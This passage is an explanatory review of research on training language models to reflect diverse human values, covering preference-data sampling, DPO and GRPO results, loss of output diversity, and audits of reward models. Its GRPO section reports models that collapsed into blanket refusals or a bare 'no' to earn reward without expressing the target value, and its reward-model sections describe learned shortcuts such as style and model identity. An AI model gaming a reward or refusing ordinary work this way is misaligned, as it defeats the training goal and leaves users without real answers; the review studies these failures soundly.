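The 21-model set differs from the other two in more than the number of models. PRISM's responses came from models available in late 2023, which had a 50-word limit. Short answers leave less room to express a value and probably produce more ties. Zhang and colleagues tested each model tuned on this set against the original model, giving both PRISM's instructions and a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments). Each of those comparisons is therefore fair, but the 21-model win rates aren't fully comparable with the others, for which the limit was 4,096 tokens.

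A cleaner test would draw longer responses from 21 current models, or ask Llama for four diverse responses of 50 words each. Comparing Llama's independent responses with its NC responses avoids most of these problems, since the same model wrote both sets for the same prompts. The evidence that NC sampling helps is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much a pool of models falls short.

The GRPO results have another problem. Training included a penalty for straying from the starting model, and the team set its strength separately for each run. At weaker penalties, models trained toward traditional or survival values tended to collapse into refusals on either of the independently sampled sets, and answered "no" to almost everything on the 21-model set. The judge presumably scored a bare "no" as more traditional or survival-oriented than many of the candidates, so a model could earn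 the reward without expressing the value in any useful way.

Stronger penalties prevented the collapse but also restricted how far the models could move. For traditional and survival values, the penalty was four or eight times as strong with the 21-model set as with NC sampling, so the GRPO results can't be used to compare how well the two teach those values. Where the penalties matched, NC sampling did better. With the 8B model and traditional values, it scored 0.827, compared with 0.512 for one model's independent responses. With the 70B model and self-expression, all three penalties were equal, and NC sampling had a win rate of 0.637, compared with 0.433 and 0.501 for the other two sets.

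The DPO results for the 8B model are the best to rely on, because the team avoided this problem by using the same penalty throughout.

### When mixed sources teach style

Drawing responses from several models can also give a tuned model something easier to learn than what the training is meant to teach. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this for safety training in *More is Less*, running DPO on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built several kinds of preference data from the same 10,000 prompts. In one version, the model being tuned wrote all the responses, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. Other versions pooled responses from six or 11 models and selected pairs the same way. Another always used GPT-4o's response as the chosen one and the tuned model's own as the rejected one.

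The source of the responses made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Every version of Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, averaged 0.63. Models trained on their own responses were the safest when given requests designed to trick them into harmful answers. The pooled versions were less safe, and the versions that paired GPT-4o's responses directly with the model's own were even less safe.

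Wang and colleagues argue that the models trained on GPT-4o's responses had found a shortcut, because they could meet the training objective by copying GPT-4o's style without learning what made an answer safe. The models' training error fell to almost zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could easily tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

The same thing could happen with values. If one model in a pool wrote most of the religious condolences and also tended to write long sentences, training on religious people's choices could teach long sentences along with religion, or instead of it. Having one model write both kinds of condolence removes this difference in style, although NC sampling can introduce others, such as an opening that names a perspective.

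The parallel is limited because learning safety is different from learning values, and the safety test used only 100 responses per model. A model is also most likely to learn the shortcut of relying on style when the chosen response always comes from the same model. In PRISM, the chosen response could come from any of the 21 models, so style was a less reliable guide to which response was chosen.

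### When training changes a model's stance

Preference data generated by a pool of models can also have chosen and rejected responses that take much the same stances. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances during training on existing datasets. They had each model answer 550 PRISM questions on 11 contested topics, five times per question, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

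SFT had a large effect that depended on the data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a 3B Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, the neutral share barely moved and the supportive share rose by 15 points. Both shifts were toward the majority stance in the training data. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat are neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive.

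Bhatia and colleagues then continued training on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback takes four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models, yet they report that training on it changed stances little or not at all. That is somewhat overstated, because their UltraFeedback results include rises of 20 and 27 points in supportive answers on climate change. Still, most changes were much smaller than those SFT had caused with WildChat.

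The team attributes this to the chosen and rejected responses taking similar stances and differing mostly in length, tone and style. This would be expected if pooling models varied wording more than values. But the team compared the overall mix of stances among chosen responses with the mix among rejected ones, and those mixes would also match if responses often disagreed and the annotator had no consistent preference between the stances. The result shows little consistent preference for one stance in the dataset, but it doesn't show that the candidate sets lack variety.

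To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had one model, Qwen2.5-72B, write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive responses as chosen in one version and the opposing ones in the other. The effect depended on the training method:

- DPO raised the 3B Llama model's supportive answers on immigration by 53 points when the supportive responses were the chosen ones. When the opposing responses were chosen, it moved the model only part of the way, because the model had rarely opposed immigration after SFT.
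- SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't refer back to the starting model, raised supportive answers by 15 points.
- PPO, the reinforcement learning method common in classic RLHF, changed them by two points or less in either direction.

PPO moved the model further when the team weakened the penalty for straying from the starting model. The unequal penalties in Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs are therefore more worrying, because penalty strength alone can determine whether a model's stance changes.

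Zhang and colleagues' results also fit the finding that much of the training effect comes from SFT. With NC sampling, SFT alone raised the 8B model to 0.696 for traditional values, and DPO then raised it to 0.812, so SFT accounted for almost two thirds of the total gain. SFT needs chosen responses that express the value, but it doesn't need a contrast between responses. A method that rarely produces such responses therefore gives the model few examples to imitate. Google DeepMind's interpretability team likewise reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT, though it warns against assuming the same of other models.

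### Variety lost during training

A model trained on varied data can still give responses that vary little. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of variety in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. It compares two versions, Think and Instruct, which went through the same kinds of training with different data. The table shows how much the variety of responses changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety. Variety was measured using embeddings and averaged over 15 tasks.

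| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's SFT data came from two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. After SFT, Instruct had kept more of its variety, which suggests that more sources help. But DPO then removed most of that advantage, and the two ended up about equally narrow. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources, because the data also differed in content and Instruct's SFT started from the Think model.

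On PRISM prompts, Think lost 78% of its variety as measured by embeddings. But when Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to compare pairs of responses, Think's still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's did not. A developer who looked only at embeddings would miss Think's contradictions, though the researchers can't tell whether these reflect a real range of viewpoints or just inconsistency.

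There was a similar loss in PLURAL, a dataset of responses designed to differ in values, which Agarwal and colleagues built from survey answers using a pool of three models. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 78% of the time using the PLURAL responses, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by chance. The PLURAL responses therefore preserved much of the difference between countries.

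Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each country with DPO, but the models were so similar that they kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' cultural profiles. SFT raised this to 30%. Developers should therefore compare the tuned models as well as the candidate sets.

For India, using survey answers to tell a model whose views to express taught the country's values better than asking it to imagine varied people. The team tested this by building a dataset of the same size from invented personas, using the same two-stage process to write the responses. It reduced the model's error by 7%, compared with 18% for PLURAL.

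### Training on varied human answers

Another option is to train on answers that people gave, so that the range of viewpoints doesn't depend on what a model generates. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks that have many valid answers, including opinion surveys and individuals' ratings. Each training example describes a task and then gives a series of answers to it, often all from the same person. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the earlier answers. When there are no earlier answers, it does best by spreading its predictions over all the likely ones.

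The team first confirmed that ordinary instruction tuning narrows models' answers. On a set of global opinion questions, the pretrained Gemma 3 12B had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.094 from people's answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The instruction-tuned version had a divergence of 0.270. Applying Spectrum Tuning to the pretrained model reduced its divergence from 0.094 to 0.077.

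The data mattered as well as the method. When Sorensen and colleagues applied the same training to an equally large set of tasks focused on knowledge and ability, the average divergence across models and tasks was 0.111, compared with 0.086 for the varied data. The lost variety also seems recoverable, since Spectrum Tuning matched people's answers as well on average when it started from instruction-tuned models as when it started from pretrained ones.

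The method was less successful at adapting to individuals. Given some of a person's World Values Survey answers, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma predicted the others correctly 42.6% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Spectrum-tuned models also scored lower than instruction-tuned ones on general ability tests, and the team did not design them as chatbots. The comparisons with human opinions used short, fixed answers, so they don't show whether a Spectrum-tuned model would offer grieving users religious condolences as often as people would want them.

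## Audits of what reward models learn

A reward model can predict people's choices fairly well without learning anything about the viewpoints in the responses. It may have learned only to give higher scores to long answers, or to answers in the style of a particular chatbot. Researchers have tested for such shortcuts in reward models trained on PRISM and Community Alignment.

### Counterfactual memorization

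Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM and on the balanced, English-language part of Community Alignment. They wanted to separate the general rules a reward model learns from what it memorizes about particular comparisons. They measured counterfactual memorization, which is the average probability that reward models give to a person's choice when the comparison was in their training data, minus the average when it wasn't.

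Suppose reward models trained on a pair give the person's choice an average probability of 0.95, and those not trained on it give 0.55. The counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.40, so the models had to memorize this choice. Another pair might get 0.95 and 0.93, a difference of only 0.02, because a general rule already predicts the choice. A pair with 0.30 and 0.28 has the same difference, but both groups of models get it wrong, so the team also analysed the two averages separately.

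To calculate the averages, the team trained a reward model on each of 25 random subsets of each dataset. Every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. The team kept each person's comparisons together, so a model tested on someone's choices had not been trained on any of that person's other choices.

Automatic tools, including language models, then coded each response for 84 features, including emotions, conversational acts such as apologising, length, politeness, compliance and flattery. The team added the datasets' own information about the annotators, the strength of their preferences and the models that wrote the responses. They trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorization from these features, then used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each group of features changed the prediction on average.

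| Group of features | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.45 | (one model) |
| Strength of people's preference | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviour | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Facts about the annotator | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Flattery | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All the features together explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

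### Recognizing the model behind a response

In PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the two responses contributed most. The reward models' input didn't include this information, so they must have picked it up from the text. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 models in nearly the same order as people's scores did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85.

A model's general popularity is a reasonable guide to which response someone will choose, except when they prefer one from a less popular model. Suppose the only religious condolence in a candidate set comes from an unpopular model, and a religious user picks it. A reward model that has learned to recognize popular models will predict the wrong choice. On unseen pairs, reward models performed substantially worse when the person had rejected the response from the generally preferred model. Reward models that had trained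 on the pair did better, which suggests they had memorized it as an exception.

The shortcut could affect much of the data, since roughly two thirds of the PRISM pairs in this study compared different models. The share is high because a first turn with four responses yields six pairs.

However, the size of the effect depends on the measure. Model identity alone explained 12% of the variation in how well reward models predicted unseen choices, but only 2% of the variation in memorization. The strength of people's preference explained 21% of the variation in memorization. The evidence that reward models use model identity to predict new choices is therefore stronger than the evidence that model identity drives memorization.

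It's also unclear how much of the shortcut depends on style. Model identity is a proxy for everything the 84 features miss, including accuracy and stance, and some of the 21 models were better than others. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute the effect to stylistic quirks, but they didn't test this, for example by rewriting all the responses in one style.

### Annotators from the second wave

Community Alignment's responses all came from one model, which removes this shortcut. But reward models trained on the dataset were worse at predicting the choices of annotators with at most a secondary education, especially when those annotators weren't in the training data. Almost all of these annotators were recruited in the dataset's second wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the reward models had memorized an artefact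 of how the dataset was built.

Another explanation is that people with less education want different things from a chatbot. In that case, the reward models' failure to predict their choices would be a failure to serve a minority, the problem the second wave was meant to address. The two explanations are hard to separate because only about 15 annotators with that level of education came from the first wave.

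### Strong preferences, compliance and length

In both datasets, memorization was highest for comparisons in which people had a strong preference. The team considers this a misuse of the models' capacity, since easy cases should follow from general rules and only hard ones should need memorizing. The training formula for PRISM used the strength of each preference, which may explain part of the result, but the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula didn't use it.

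Community Alignment doesn't record how strongly each annotator preferred a response, so the team estimated preference strength from how often different people chose each response to the same prompt. A weak preference in this dataset therefore means that people disagreed. Reward models did worse on such prompts even after training on them, and some of this error is unavoidable. If six people pick a secular condolence and four pick a religious one, a model that predicts the same choice for everyone must be wrong about at least four of them.

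Reward models trained on either dataset also favoured responses that complied with the request. In PRISM, they had to memorize the cases in which someone preferred a refusal. They tended to favour longer and more complex responses on unseen PRISM pairs, despite the 50-word limit. Length had a less consistent effect in Community Alignment.

All these results come from a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The team repeated a reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and found much the same pattern, but it draws no conclusions about models above 10 billion. It also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out data peaked after one. The extra passes make memorization easier to study, but the results probably overstate how much of it a developer would see.

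### Looking for stance

The 84 features mostly describe style and conversational behaviour, and none records whether a response is traditional or secular. The main analysis can therefore show that reward models learned shortcuts, but not whether they also learned people's values.

In a second analysis, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the difference between two responses using a few of 32 learned features, and had a language model describe each feature. One feature in PRISM, whether a response "states a definite stance on sensitive issues", distinguished about 8% of pairs. The pairs that reward models predicted only moderately well, whether or not the models had trained on them, often included opinionated answers on political topics. The team suggests that the better answer in these pairs depends on the user's stance.

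In Community Alignment, a feature for using bullet-point lists distinguished about half the pairs, while one for interpreting subjects in "spiritual/mythic terms" distinguished about 2%. The 2% figure is uncertain because, when another language model checked the description, it matched the feature only loosely.

### What a dataset can measure

The team adapted this technique from *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to seven preference datasets. The paper distinguishes a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its candidate responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict people's choices. Developers can check the measurable preferences before paying anyone to choose between responses.

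Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses differed more in topic and values, such as whether they discussed social justice or recommended luxury over economy. This is the most direct evidence that the two ways of generating candidate responses produce different kinds of variety. But PRISM asked people to raise controversial subjects, which models are more likely to decline to discuss, so the prompts could explain part of the difference. Milli, one of Movva's co-authors, also co-wrote the Community Alignment paper.

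A model asked for diverse values can bring them up where they are irrelevant, and annotators may then reject those responses. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues looked at examples and concluded that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. Someone who wants a packing list may care about the environment and still not want advice on carbon emissions. A reward model trained on such choices could learn to penalise environmental values everywhere, including in answers to people who ask about them.

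They also found that annotators differed by far the most over writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points, which most people disliked but an estimated 18% preferred. Adjusting for each person's taste on this one feature improved predictions slightly, so the data does contain individual differences. The clearest difference is about layout rather than values, but value-laden features appear in fewer pairs, which makes differences between people harder to detect.

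Chatbot Arena's users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers, and this affects what a reward model learns from their votes. When researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 clearest cases and retrained a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experiment changed the data directly.

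### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of its values may come from that model rather than from preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested what reward models inherit. Ten leading reward models scored every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

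Two reward models from the same developer were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Google's Gemma scored "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. Across the ten reward models, the top ten answers for Gemma-based models included an average of five about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about individual achievement or freedom.

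Christian and colleagues found the same split in the underlying language models. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data, and they describe it as surprisingly durable. One-word answers are far from everyday replies, but the finding is a problem for anyone collecting data about values, because people's choices can't correct a reward model's initial leaning if the candidate responses all take the same stance.

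### Responses that people disagree about

The *Artificial Hivemind* study also tested how well reward models track people's opinions of open-ended answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 ratings on 50 prompts from their Infinity-Chat collection, with 25 people judging each item. People scored a single response from 1 to 5 in 18,750 of the ratings and compared two responses in the other 12,500.

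The team then correlated the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four judge models and 56 language models. A language model's score was based on the probability it assigned to the response. The correlations were lower for responses of similar quality and for responses that people disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that current models are poorly calibrated to people's ratings when tastes differ.

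Part of this drop would occur even if the models were no worse on those responses. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus a random error, and both the average rating and the error vary by about one point. The score's correlation with the average rating is then 0.71. Among responses whose average ratings vary by only half a point, the same errors give a correlation of 0.45. Choosing responses of similar quality narrows the range of average ratings. Choosing contested responses probably does too, because a response that gets every rating from 1 to 5 equally often must average 3. A fairer test would measure how well half the people's ratings predict the other half's on the same responses. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't examine this result in their reanalysis.

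The ratings also measure general quality, so people could be disagreeing about humour or length as easily as about values. Even a reward model that predicted the average rating perfectly would give the same score to a response that everyone finds mediocre and one that half of people love and half hate.

### Reward models that represent disagreement

Some newer reward models output a range of scores instead of one. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the technique behind many image generators to draw 32 possible scores for each response. They compared these scores with HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. The model's scores formed separate clusters for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings were within a point of each other, and for 63% of responses that some people rated low and others high.

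The model matched the spread of people's helpfulness ratings better than simple baselines did. For correctness, a baseline that used the same overall spread of ratings for every response did better than the model on two of three measures. The model therefore captures some disagreement, but not reliably enough to show whether a given response is contested.

Simpler versions give each response an average score and a spread, but choices alone can't determine both numbers. In the simplest such model, doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) discusses this problem and addresses it by adding rough labels such as "good", "normal" and "bad".

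Another approach is to train several reward models. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a group pairwise calibrated if the share of models that score one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer the secular condolence and 40% the religious one, three of five equally weighted reward models should score the secular reply higher. Developers could then tune a separate language model on each reward model. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small group is enough to approximate this calibration well. In their experiments, such groups matched the split in people's preferences better than any single reward model could.

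The method works without data on who made which choice, so it can't recover real groups of people. If half of annotators prefer religious condolences and half prefer cautious career advice, the percentages don't show whether these are the same people. One of the reward models could therefore represent a combination of views that few people hold.

Calibration also depends on which responses people compare, because the definition averages the squared error over pairs drawn from the original language model. If 8% of those pairs mix a traditional response with another kind, a group of reward models could be wrong by 40 percentage points on every mixed pair, match people perfectly on the rest, and have an average squared error of only about 0.013.
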